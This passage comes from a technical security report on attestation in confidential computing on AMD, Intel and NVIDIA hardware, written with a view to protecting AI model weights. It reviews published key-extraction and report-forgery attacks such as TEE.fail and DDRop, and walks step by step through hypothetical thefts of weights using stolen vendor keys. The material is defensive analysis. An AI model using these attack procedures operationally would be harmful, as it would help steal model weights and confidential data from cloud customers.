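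The second procedure leaves every bit of the seed set to 1, so the chip can no longer sign valid reports. The attacker has the original seed and can still sign reports as that chip. With either method, the attacker can produce reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released.

### AMD's answer

Shen and Qin reported the bootloader attack, which they call MilanLaunchy, to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first set publication for 24 February, then asked to delay it until 12 May because some Ryzen Threadripper PRO workstation processors have the same boot ROM and no versioned key to limit the damage. The researchers reported the fuse attack on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". It reasoned that the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed.

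On 12 May AMD published security brief SB-3045, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026). AMD calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and writes that the attack is not possible on Milan firmware from version 1.0.0.3 onward. For the Threadripper PRO chips, it recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the flash memory. The brief does not mention the fuse attack.

The fuse attack depends on the earlier flaw, as AMD says, but the 2021 fix never stopped anyone from running the flawed bootloader. With the fix, a verifier that checks versions rejects the keys available to that bootloader, but an attacker with the root seed has a valid key for every version. AMD also says that MilanLaunchy does not work on modern firmware, but this does not prevent the attack because the attacker chooses the firmware.

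AMD would have had a better defence if it had argued instead that it could do nothing useful to the chips themselves. It cannot replace the boot ROM. Even if new firmware could switch on the checksums, an attacker would not install it on their own processor, and a verifier could not tell a protected chip from an unprotected one. But this defence would still leave AMD's customers without a warning. The brief lists Milan as mitigated in version 1.0.0.3 or higher, so a company that follows it will set that version as its minimum and believe it has blocked the attack.

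### Forged reports without a stolen key

Some attacks deceive the firmware that uses the key without extracting the key from the chip. An administrator could load malicious microcode through a signature flaw that AMD has since fixed, and someone with physical access can tamper with the memory bus. The attack in *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, needs only software.

SEV-SNP protects memory with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page. When an operator turns SEV-SNP on, the Secure Processor writes the table's initial contents to main memory. These writes travel over Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor, and the motherboard's firmware sets some of the routing rules. The firmware is supposed to lock the rules before the operating system starts, but the Secure Processor did not check that they were locked.

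A malicious operator can install motherboard firmware that skips the lock, then change the rules so that the Secure Processor's writes have no effect. The Secure Processor reports that it has set up the protection, but the table still contains whatever the operator put there. The hypervisor can then write to memory that should be protected, including the page where the Secure Processor stores a virtual machine's launch measurement.

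That page is encrypted, but nothing checks whether someone has altered it. The attacker starts an honest virtual machine, copies its encrypted measurement, and later pastes it over a malicious machine's measurement. The chip then signs a report containing the expected measurement. In experiments on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, this succeeded every time. The company's key server would receive a report signed by a genuine chip and release the key to the weights.

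The same access lets an attacker turn on debugging after attestation, because the page also stores the flag that permits it. With debugging on, the Secure Processor will decrypt a virtual machine's memory at the hypervisor's request. Overwriting the encrypted flag with random data turns it on half the time, and in about 1,000 trials the attack took 1.97 attempts on average. The report that the customer checked was accurate when the chip signed it, and the virtual machine cannot detect the change.

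Schlüter and colleagues told AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixed firmware in November and December, and published its bulletin, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April. The bulletin describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products but also lists fixes for Milan and Genoa. It gives the minimum SVN of the SNP firmware that a verifier should require in a report:

| Processor line | Minimum SNP firmware SVN |
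|---|---|
| Milan | 29 |
| Genoa and Siena | 28 |
| Turin | 5 |

The VCEK can contain this kind of problem. The attacker never learns a seed, so a Turin machine running SNP firmware 4 cannot sign as version 5, and a key server that requires version 5 rejects every machine without the fix. Milan is the exception, because an attacker with a root seed can sign as version 29 on a machine that never received the update.

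The second attack from the same group makes the Secure Processor perform changes that the hypervisor is not allowed to make. The Secure Processor carries out some memory operations at the hypervisor's request with its own privileges, the highest on the chip. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde moved the addresses of internal control registers so that they overlapped with ordinary memory. When the hypervisor requested a harmless copy, the Secure Processor overwrote the registers. They used this to turn off the checks on memory access by attached devices, then had a graphics card replace the measurement in a virtual machine's protected page. The attack worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

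The researchers reported this attack in September 2025, and the fixes are in firmware packages that AMD released that November and December. Giersfeld and colleagues demonstrated a forgery without extracting a key, and they used only publicly documented registers for fear of damaging the machine. AMD (2026) writes that one of the two underlying flaws, which it lists for Genoa and Turin but not for Milan, could potentially let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. Such an attacker might also be able to extract the seeds for the running firmware version.

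In September 2026 AMD removed the minimum versions for attestation from the bulletin for this fix, so a relying party cannot use it to decide which reports to reject. The packages appear to be the ones that fix the Fabricked flaw, so the minimums above are a reasonable starting point. Meeting them may not prove that a machine has the whole package, because an operator can update the SNP firmware separately.

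More attacks of this kind have followed. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how to redirect the Secure Processor's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled device, so that the processor passes its own startup checks while the memory protections stay uninitialised. According to Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, the attack requires control of the server's hypervisor and its BIOS, the motherboard firmware.

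### What a Milan report can still show

A valid signature on a Milan report shows that the signer has a secret belonging to a chip that AMD certified, but it no longer shows which firmware the chip runs, what code is in the virtual machine, or that a protected virtual machine exists.

The 2026 software attack changed little for an attacker who buys a chip, because the voltage attack had already made forgery possible with about $42 of equipment. It matters more for a customer's trust in its cloud provider, because an administrator can now take the root seed from a Milan server in a guarded data centre without touching the machine. Protecting customers from such administrators is the main purpose of SEV-SNP.

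The company could accept only chips known to belong to its provider. This would rule out seeds extracted from processors that an attacker had bought, but not seeds extracted by the provider's own staff or by someone else before the provider acquired the chip. Accepting only the provider's shared key, the VLEK, has a similar weakness. Shen and Qin write that AMD uses the VCEK to protect the VLEK on its way to each chip, so an administrator with one Milan server's root seed might be able to decrypt the key that all the provider's Milan servers share. The researchers did not test this.

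Milan reports are still useful against weaker attackers. Both ways of reading the fuses require restarts, so an intruder who briefly controls a running hypervisor, but cannot restart the server or rewrite its flash memory, cannot use either to get the seed. Reports also reveal accidental mistakes, such as a forgotten update. For something as valuable as model weights, the simplest course is to leave Milan's root out of the verifier's trust anchors, which is easy because AMD has a separate root for each product line.

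The evidence on newer processors is thinner. The table lists the chips on which researchers demonstrated each attack.

| Generation | Key extraction | Forgery through Infinity Fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Naples (Zen 1) | 2019 and 2021 | Not tested |
| Rome (Zen 2) | 2021 | Not tested |
| Milan (Zen 3) | 2021 and 2026 | Not tested, but AMD issued fixes |
| Genoa (Zen 4) | None of the three | BREAKFAST |
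| Turin (Zen 5) | None of the three | Fabricked and BREAKFAST |

Shen and Qin ran their experiments only on the EPYC 7413, a Milan model. They compared firmware samples from other generations and concluded that the decryption flaw does not affect Zen 4 or Zen 5. On those chips, the signed header contains a hash of the decrypted firmware, which the chip checks before running anything. They did not test whether the fuses on Genoa or Turin accept the same writes, which would require another way to run code on the Secure Processor.

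In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, a bulletin published on 11 August 2026, AMD thanks Shen for a further report and describes issues on Milan, Genoa and Turin that could let someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor. AMD considers the issues outside SEV-SNP's threat model but fixed them in firmware from November and December 2025. The bulletin does not mention keys, but every extraction from 2019 onward began with code running on that processor, so these issues may have offered a way to extract keys.

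AMD tells customers to identify a fixed machine by a bit in its platform information. An uncompromised machine sets this bit correctly, but anyone with a stolen seed can forge the whole report, including the bit. On Milan, AMD did not raise the bootloader's SVN with this fix, so a verifier cannot tell from the signature whether a machine has the repaired bootloader or the one before it.

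## Device keys extracted from Intel processors, 2018 to 2026

On AMD's chips the signing key stays inside the Secure Processor, so an attacker has to run code there to get it. Intel's signing keys belong to two enclaves, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE) and the Quoting Enclave. Both run on the main cores and keep their data, encrypted, in the server's ordinary memory modules, so anyone who can read enclave memory can steal the keys that attestation depends on. Researchers first stole them with software, and since 2025 they have done it with a cheap circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

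### Software attacks and unpatched machines

In August 2018, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, the first attack to extract device keys from Intel processors. To save time, a processor runs some instructions before it has finished checking permissions, and discards the results if a check fails. On the affected Intel chips, an instruction could briefly use enclave data in the fastest cache before the processor rejected it. The discarded work left traces that an attacker could measure.

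Researchers used Foreshadow to obtain the key that encrypted the Quoting Enclave's stored files, then used it to decrypt the machine's EPID private key. Because EPID signatures are anonymous, nobody could identify the quotes signed with the stolen key. Intel released new microcode and issued new attestation keys to updated machines.

Later flaws allowed the same theft. In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin used CacheOut, an attack that reads an enclave's memory, to steal attestation keys and pass off fake enclaves as genuine.

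In 2022 several of the same researchers published SGX.fail, which examined how products that relied on SGX had responded to such flaws. Some still accepted machines without the fixes, including PowerDVD, a program that plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, and Secret Network, a blockchain that processes transactions in SGX enclaves to keep them private. The researchers joined Secret Network with a machine that had a published flaw and extracted the master key that decrypts the network's transactions. Intel's service reported unpatched machines as out of date, but the relying parties admitted them anyway, perhaps because a strict rule would have shut out many of their users.

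### A claim about the fuses

In August 2024 Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, announced that his team had extracted both SGX root keys, the provisioning key and the sealing key, from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel sold Gemini Lake chips for low-cost PCs. Anyone with both root keys could compute every SGX key on that chip, and no update could change the root keys.

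Intel replied that the researchers had physical access to a machine without the fixes for flaws it had dealt with years earlier. It added that an attacker would still have to break the encryption on the extracted key, and that the result would affect only that machine. But researchers who commented at the time said that every chip in the family uses the same key for this encryption, so recovering that shared key once would help against the others too. Gemini Lake is not a server family, though, and nobody has publicly shown the same extraction on a Xeon, Intel's server line.

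### Why encrypted memory leaks

The attacks of 2025 work on current servers and exploit the way these servers encrypt memory. The processor encrypts each small block using AES-XTS, a standard method in which the result depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, physical address, data)

The memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An attacker watching the memory cannot decrypt a block, but they can tell when a value at an address repeats. If they also know which values are possible, they can build a dictionary that pairs each ciphertext with its value. For example, if a program stores either "yes" or "no" at an address, an attacker who has seen the ciphertext for each can read every later answer.

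SGX on older PCs did not have this weakness. Its encryption also used a value that changed on every write, Sakurai explains, so the same data was encrypted differently each time. Intel gave up that design partly for speed. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the simpler encryption let Intel raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, which servers need. AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic.

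A dictionary is enough to steal a signing key. To sign with ECDSA, the algorithm for both the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) and the attestation key, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k*. The signature is a pair (*r*, *s*), where *r* comes from *k* and

s = k⁻¹ (z + r·d) mod n

Here *z* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a fixed public number. Anyone who has the signature knows everything in this equation except *k* and *d*, so someone who learns *k* can solve for the private key:

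d = r⁻¹ (s·k − z) mod n

To compute *r*, the signing software first prepares a table of intermediate results, then fetches one entry for each group of a few bits of *k*. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. Careful programmers write this code so that its timing and the addresses it reads don't depend on *k*, but the code still has to write each chosen entry to memory. The attacker looks up the ciphertext of that entry in their dictionary and learns the corresponding bits of *k*. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation.

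### WireTap

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap on 30 September 2025. They recorded memory traffic on a third-generation Xeon server using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and gives access to the signals passing through. The server has DDR4 memory, the predecessor of today's DDR5. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, they slowed the memory bus so that their logic analyser, which records digital signals, could keep up.

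The parts for the WireTap attack cost less than $1,000, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes them as readily available second-hand electronics. The researchers extracted the Quoting Enclave's attestation key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Intel's verification library accepted quotes they forged with the key. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks, including Secret Network, whose test network they joined with a forged quote and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

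### TEE.fail and the certification key

Intel's newer servers, the only ones that run TDX, use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to tap. On 28 October 2025 the same group, with new members, disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5. They presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment needed for such work. The figure comes from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a 2020 study by Lee, Jung and colleagues that used the addresses on the bus to reconstruct which parts of memory an enclave was reading. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers not designed for the job. The whole set-up again cost under $1,000.

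The hardware gave them only a narrow view. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before SGX or TDX will run, which makes 16 channels, and the interposer can watch one. The attacker controls the server's operating system, though, and can use it to bring the secret into view:

1. The researchers worked out how the processor spreads physical addresses over the memory modules.
2. They changed the operating system's kernel so that the enclave's data of interest went to the channel they were watching.
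3. They kept flushing the processor's caches, which forced the data out to main memory.
4. They paused and resumed the enclave at chosen points, to keep it in step with the logic analyser.

The attack targeted the PCE, the Intel-signed enclave that holds the PCK, and extracted the PCK from a machine whose status in Intel's tables was "UpToDate". Updates would not have prevented this, because the flaw is in the encryption hardware. An update gives the machine a new PCK, but an attacker who owns the machine can install the update and extract the new key the same way.

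A stolen PCK is more useful than the attestation key that WireTap took, because its holder can certify any number of attestation keys. Suppose the thief now wants the company's model weights, and sends its key server a forged TDX quote. The server goes through the checks that Intel prescribes:

- The PCK certificate leads up to Intel's root and is on no revocation list.
- The PCK's signature on the Quoting Enclave's local report is valid. The thief wrote that report, copying in the enclave identity that Intel publishes and adding the hash of an attestation key they had generated themselves.
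- The patch level in the certificate is current, because the thief took the key from a fully updated machine.
- The measurement and the random number match, because the thief can write any contents into the quote.

So the server releases the weights' decryption key to the thief, who no longer needs a TDX machine because any computer can sign a quote with the extracted key. An illustration on the researchers' poster shows a quote that reads "I am a 1000% Real Genuine TDX CVM" (confidential virtual machine).

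### What the team forged

Chuang and colleagues tried the key on systems in real use, including BuilderNet, which the company Flashbots launched. BuilderNet's operators assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain inside TDX virtual machines, and it handles millions of dollars each month. Users send it trades that nobody else has seen, relying on TDX to keep the operators from reading them. With a forged quote, a malicious operator can obtain the system's configuration secrets and place their own trades ahead of users' without being detected.

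The other demonstration is directly relevant to AI. Phala Network's dstack is a toolkit for running ordinary software containers in TDX virtual machines, and some applications use it together with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The researchers presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They then ran two dstack applications with no TEE protection, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

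This was a relay attack, and the researchers did not extract a key from any NVIDIA chip. It worked because the Intel quote that should have exposed the malicious software was forged. The operator of such a service could have read a customer's confidential prompts even if the customer had checked both vendors' signatures.

Protecting Intel's two attestation enclaves better would not be enough either. The researchers showed this with a second attack on Secret Network, which had a market value of about $57 million. They used the interposer to read a private key from the network's own enclave, without attacking the PCK, and that key gave them the master key shared by all the network's machines. Any enclave that handles a long-lived secret is exposed in the same way if an attacker can reach its memory.

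### AMD

The same equipment works on AMD servers, though it has extracted less there. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor.

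They did not extract the VCEK. The summary in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* likewise lists extraction of the full PCK on Intel but only a renewed leak from ciphertext on AMD. The likely reason is that the Secure Processor has its own internal memory, which a board on the memory bus cannot monitor.

The difference matters to a key server. On AMD, an interposer exposes only the secrets of virtual machines on the server where it is installed. An attacker who installed one on the server running the company's virtual machine might recover the private key that the machine uses to receive the weights, but the weights would be safe on all other servers.

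### DDRop

Unlike TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic, an active interposer interferes with memory operations, so it also threatens data that the attacker cannot read. The first cheap one, Battering RAM, appeared in autumn 2025 and redirected the processor's reads and writes to other addresses in DDR4 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device behaved normally during startup and passed all trust checks, then turned malicious "with just a flip of a switch". DDR5's redesigned command format makes this redirection impractical.

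In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another attack, which uses an interposer to make memory modules ignore writes. DDR5 modules check each command for errors and raise an alert if they find one. The interposer corrupts a write command so that the module discards it, then blocks the alert. The old data stays in place, and the processor doesn't detect the failed write.

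Current server TEEs cannot detect stale data because their encryption does not provide freshness, a way to tell new data from old. Stale data was valid ciphertext when the processor wrote it, so it still decrypts correctly.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of parts | Result on Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Attestation key; forged SGX quotes |
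| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | PCK; forged SGX and TDX quotes |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | False measurement in a genuine TDX report |

The attack on TDX goes after the page tables, which determine the physical memory that each of a virtual machine's addresses refers to. Because the hypervisor cannot be trusted with them, TDX encrypts them under the virtual machine's own key and lets only the TDX module change them. An attack runs as follows:

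1. The attacker starts a virtual machine of their own and leaves chosen data in a page of memory.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to turn that page into a new page table.
3. The module fills the page with empty entries, and the interposer discards the writes.
4. The attacker's data is still there and decrypts into page-table entries, which connect the attacker's virtual machine to any physical address they choose.

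This works every time. In TDX's default mode, which Intel calls logical integrity, the attacker can then corrupt other virtual machines' data. De Meulemeester and colleagues overwrote the encrypted settings of a victim virtual machine. The settings then decrypted to random values, so each attempt had a 50% chance of turning on the debug flag. With debugging on, the hypervisor copied out the victim's memory unencrypted. The researchers then restored the original settings, and the victim kept running with no sign of the intrusion.

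To forge attestation, the attacker uses their own virtual machine. The TDX module records the launch measurement in the machine's control structure, which is encrypted with that machine's key, so the attacker can write values there that decrypt correctly. They replace the measurement of a backdoored virtual machine with the measurement of the company's approved image and ask for a report. The TDX module returns a valid report with the false measurement, and the company's key server would release the weights to the backdoored machine. Schlüter and colleagues' Fabricked attack did much the same to AMD's Zen 5 in software, but AMD could fix that with firmware.

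TDX also has an optional cryptographic integrity mode, which adds an authentication code to each block of memory. Intel had recommended it after Battering RAM as extra protection against redirected addresses. It stops DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the attacker's own measurement, because that forgery only involves memory encrypted under a single key. It also does not hide repeated ciphertext from a passive interposer.

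DDRop forges a report on a genuine chip without giving the attacker its device key, so the attacker needs the interposer in a machine that the verifier accepts. By contrast, an attacker stealing a PCK can use any Intel server and discard the server afterwards. But DDRop is much easier to hide than TEE.fail, which requires bulky equipment and a slowed memory bus. The DDRop board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the attacker does the rest in software without another visit. The researchers have published the board's design and firmware.

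The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the device can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but they claim to have forged attestation only for Intel's TDX.

### No repair for existing chips

Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, so the flaw will remain for the life of every affected chip already sold. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected DDR5 platforms as the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. Intel has revoked the researchers' demonstration key, but it cannot revoke a key it does not know was stolen.

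Intel has decided to end SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids server processors and will support existing machines into the early 2030s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* notes that the company does not give security as a reason and that customers prefer to protect whole virtual machines. TDX attestation still depends on the PCE, an SGX enclave, so Intel will need somewhere else to keep the PCK. It could then move the key out of main memory, as AMD does. Intel has promised improved attestation for TDX but has not said whether it will move the key.

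### Who has physical access

Intel and AMD both say these attacks fall outside what their products protect against. After TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel took the same view of WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. It wrote that its server memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, and noted that its engineers had published this in 2021. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

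Asad and colleagues defend this position, and take the interposer attacks as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the model.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that secure enclaves should guard against exactly this kind of physical access. This is wrong as a reading of the vendors' documents, since Intel and AMD had excluded such attacks in writing, but it is closer to describing what customers believe they are buying. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), a design for renting computers from strangers, gives the attacker full physical control of the machine but assumes that they cannot forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail had shown months earlier that physical control lets an attacker forge them. *EnclaveX* includes memory probing among the physical attacks its design withstands but excludes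 side channels, and TEE.fail is both a memory-probing attack and a side-channel attack.

Chuang and colleagues object that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, yet many applications use them to avoid trusting an operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid attestation quote, wherever it is. Intel advises relying parties to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", but a quote doesn't give the machine's location, so a customer who has only a quote cannot follow this advice.

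The vendors' argument does not settle the matter for Intel's chips, because an attacker no longer needs physical access to the customer's own server. A PCK extracted from a second-hand Xeon will deceive any key server that accepts every genuine chip. WireTap draws the same conclusion for blockchains and recommends "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes".

Intel suggests that owners use the certificates they hold to show which platforms they control. Chuang and colleagues similarly propose accepting only processors in places known to be secure. Neither measure stops people who can reach those machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians and contractors, someone who swaps a memory module while a server is in transit, and authorities who compel a provider to give them access. Any of them could install DDRop in a few minutes, and the customer would see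 nothing unusual in the next attestation report.

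## What a stolen root or firmware signing key could forge

Someone who extracts a key from a chip can impersonate only that chip, but someone who stole the chipmaker's keys could impersonate chips that were never made, or get real chips to run altered firmware. There is no public record of anyone taking an attestation root or intermediate key from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, so the evidence for what a thief could do comes mostly from the designs.

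An insider could steal such a key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that a single malicious employee can compromise a component used in many products. It also lists the assumptions users of today's TEEs must make, including that nobody, not even the manufacturer, knows a chip's root secret. Intel does not meet that assumption because, by its own account, it keeps each chip's provisioning key. AMD almost certainly doesn't meet it either.

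### Root and intermediate keys

A thief with a root key could certify their own intermediate key, use that to certify a signing key generated on a laptop, and use the signing key to sign forged attestation reports. A thief with an existing intermediate key could skip the first step. Neither thief needs a TEE, physical access to a server or control of a host. Building the root's public key into the verifier stops an attacker from substituting a false root, but does not protect against someone who has the real root's private key.

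AMD's intermediate key, the ASK, is probably easier to steal than its root key, because the Key Distribution Service (KDS) uses the ASK to sign certificates on request. An intruder with deep access to the KDS might not need to copy the key, since a few fraudulent signing requests would produce certificates valid for seven years.

Under AMD's specification, an intermediate key separate from the ASK signs VLEK certificates, so a thief would need that key or the root key to forge a cloud provider's VLEK certificate. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, instead describes the ASK as signing the certificates for both the VCEK and the VLEK.

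Intel's keys cover more processor models than AMD's. A thief with AMD's Genoa root could not forge a Turin report, but one with Intel's SGX root could forge quotes for any processor model. Intel's Platform intermediate, one level below the root, certifies multi-socket servers of every model, so its theft would do more harm than the theft of an AMD root. The thief would fill in a model code and security version numbers (SVNs) that Intel's tables list as up to date. NVIDIA's GPU intermediates are narrower, since each covers one GPU model or one provisioner's output.

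AMD's separation helps only customers who make use of it. A key server that accepts Milan, Genoa and Turin trusts three roots, and the theft of any one is enough to deceive it. If each root had the same small chance *p* of theft, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)³ ≈ 3p

compared with *p* for a single root. If AMD keeps all three in the same place, one break-in could take them all. The benefit goes to a company that accepts only the newest line.

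### Taking the weights with a stolen intermediate

Suppose a thief has the ASK for Turin and a copy of the company's encrypted model weights, which an employee of the cloud operator could have made.

1. On an ordinary laptop, the thief generates an ECDSA key pair to serve as a VCEK.
2. They write a VCEK certificate with an invented chip identifier and current version numbers, and sign it with the ASK.
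3. They ask the company's key server for the weights' decryption key, and receive a random number.
4. They generate another key pair for the reply and write an attestation report that contains a hash of its public key and the random number. They add the measurement that the company expects, which they can calculate because all parties can inspect the loader.
5. They sign the report with the key from step 1 and send it with the forged certificate.

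The key server follows the forged report's certificates up to its built-in root and finds none of them on the revocation list. The report shows current versions, the expected measurement and the debug flag off, so the server sends the decryption key to a laptop that may not contain an AMD processor. If the company also wants a GPU report, the thief can relay one from a genuine GPU, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

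This works only if the key server accepts the certificate that arrives with the report. If it downloads the certificate from AMD instead, the lookup should fail for an invented chip identifier, because AMD has no secret for that chip. If the thief used a real chip's identifier, AMD would return a certificate for that chip's public key, and the thief's signature would fail verification. To get past this check, the thief would also have to intercept the key server's connection to AMD or control a cache from which the server downloads certificates. Looking up the certificate from AMD later would also expose a forgery.

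This check is harder for Intel and NVIDIA hardware. For an Intel multi-socket server with indirect registration, every certificate request must include a manifest that only the owner has. An NVIDIA GPU supplies its own identity certificate, and the revocation query identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, not by its public key. If a thief copied the serial number from a genuine GPU's certificate into a forged one, the query would return the genuine certificate's status.

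### Stores of device secrets

A thief who copied AMD's seeds or Intel's provisioning keys could impersonate existing chips. Downloading those chips' certificates directly from the vendor wouldn't expose the forgery, because the certificates are genuine. Checking against a list of the chips that belong to the company's cloud provider wouldn't expose it either, because the thief could sign as one of them. To impersonate a multi-socket Intel server, the thief would also need its platform keys, which Intel stores only for owners who chose direct registration.

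The VLEK seeds that AMD holds would be especially useful to an attacker targeting one cloud provider's customers, because a single seed covers all of that provider's machines in a product line.

Probably nobody would notice the forged reports. They would match real chips and real certificates, and the vendor would see no unusual requests because a chip signs its reports without contacting anyone. A customer might become suspicious if the same chip seemed to be in two places at once, but a report does not give a location.

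### Taking the weights with a stolen firmware key

A firmware signing key cannot certify anything on current chips, so a thief also needs a genuine processor and enough control of the host to install firmware on it. A cloud operator's administrator has both, as does anyone who buys a server.

On AMD's Naples processors, the root key also signed the firmware, so a thief who had it could have either faked a server or run forged firmware on a real one. As far as Buhren and colleagues could tell, the whole series shared this key.

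Now suppose that an administrator at the cloud provider has AMD's firmware signing key for Turin.

1. The administrator changes the SNP firmware so that it puts the company's expected measurement into every report. They give it the current version number and sign it with AMD's key.
2. They write it to the server's flash memory through the remote management controller, and restart the server.
3. The chip accepts the signature and, because the version number is the same, gives the altered firmware the same signing key as the original.
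4. They start a virtual machine that contains the company's loader and an extra program, which copies out whatever the loader decrypts.
5. The firmware signs a report with the false measurement, and the company's key server releases the decryption key.

If an attacker uses a stolen firmware signing key to run altered firmware on a real chip, every certificate is genuine and the chip may be on the provider's list. The customer also can't rely on checks the chip makes for them. Asad and colleagues describe an optional Identity Block, in which the customer signs the expected measurement in advance and the firmware refuses to start a virtual machine that doesn't match. The newest report format also records which mitigations are active. Altered firmware could skip the Identity Block check and write anything in the mitigation fields.

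An administrator with AMD's real key could also sign firmware under version 255 to get the equivalent of the chip's root seed, as Shen and Qin did on Milan, and then forge reports on any computer. The administrator would not need to burn any fuses first.

Shen and Qin suggest mixing the firmware-signing public key into the derivation of the seeds, so that firmware signed with a different key gets different seeds. This would stop their attack, but not a thief with AMD's own signing key, whose firmware would still get the usual seeds. Hashing the firmware's code into the seeds, as in DICE, would stop both.

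On Intel's processors, the equivalent target is the key that signs Intel's attestation enclaves. A thief with that key could write a substitute Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), which should get the same Provisioning Certification Key as the real one and could send that key out unencrypted. Unlike the TEE.fail attack, this would require only software on any SGX machine. On an NVIDIA GPU, the target would be the engine that can read the identity key, because code running there could certify any attestation key.

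### Reference values and result tokens

A thief with Intel's TCB signing key could list a flawed machine as up to date, then use the flaws to extract the machine's keys. The thief could also sign a false enclave identity so that verifiers accept the thief's own Quoting Enclave. That enclave could run on a genuine, fully patched machine and sign quotes for code that never ran.

The thief has to get the false file to the verifier, which is easiest for a cloud operator that runs the verifier's local cache. A key server that downloads its tables from Intel would not receive the false file unless the thief had also broken into Intel's service or intercepted the connection. The false file would differ from Intel's public copy, so anyone who compared the two would see the forgery.

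A thief who stole only NVIDIA's key for reference values could do less. GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so the thief could not approve their own, but they could make an old, flawed release look current. AMD's certificate service has no separate key of this kind because the ASK's signature also covers the version numbers.

An attacker targeting a customer who relies on a hosted verification service would find a token-signing key the most convenient to steal, because forging a token requires no chip, quote or certificate. Intel Trust Authority's combined tokens include NVIDIA's findings, so a thief who stole one Intel key could forge a token vouching for both a fake processor and a fake GPU. NVIDIA limits the damage from theft of its own token key by giving the key a certificate that lasts 24 hours, after which the thief has to steal the next key. A verification service could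 detect forged tokens only if relying parties sent them back for comparison with its records.

| Stolen item | What the thief can forge | What else they need | Reach | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Intermediates, and through them certificates for chips that don't exist | A connection to the relying party | AMD: one product line. Intel: all SGX and TDX. NVIDIA: all GPUs under that root | A relying party that looks up the chip with the vendor |
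| Intermediate key | Certificates for chips that don't exist | A connection to the relying party | AMD: one product line. Intel: all single-socket or all multi-socket machines. NVIDIA: one GPU model or provisioner | A relying party that looks up the chip with the vendor |
| Store of device secrets | Reports from real chips | A connection to the relying party | Every chip in the store | Probably nobody |
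| Firmware signing key | Firmware that reports false measurements | A genuine chip and control of its host | Every chip that accepts the key | Probably nobody |
| Reference-value key | Files that approve flawed firmware or, on Intel, a false Quoting Enclave | A genuine chip and a way to deliver the file | Verifiers that receive the file | Anyone who compares it with the vendor's copy |
| Token-signing key | Approvals with no chip behind them | A connection to the relying party | Customers who rely on the service's tokens alone | The service, if it sees the token |

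For a root or intermediate key, "reach" means the range of machines that the thief could impersonate.

### Running machines and past sessions

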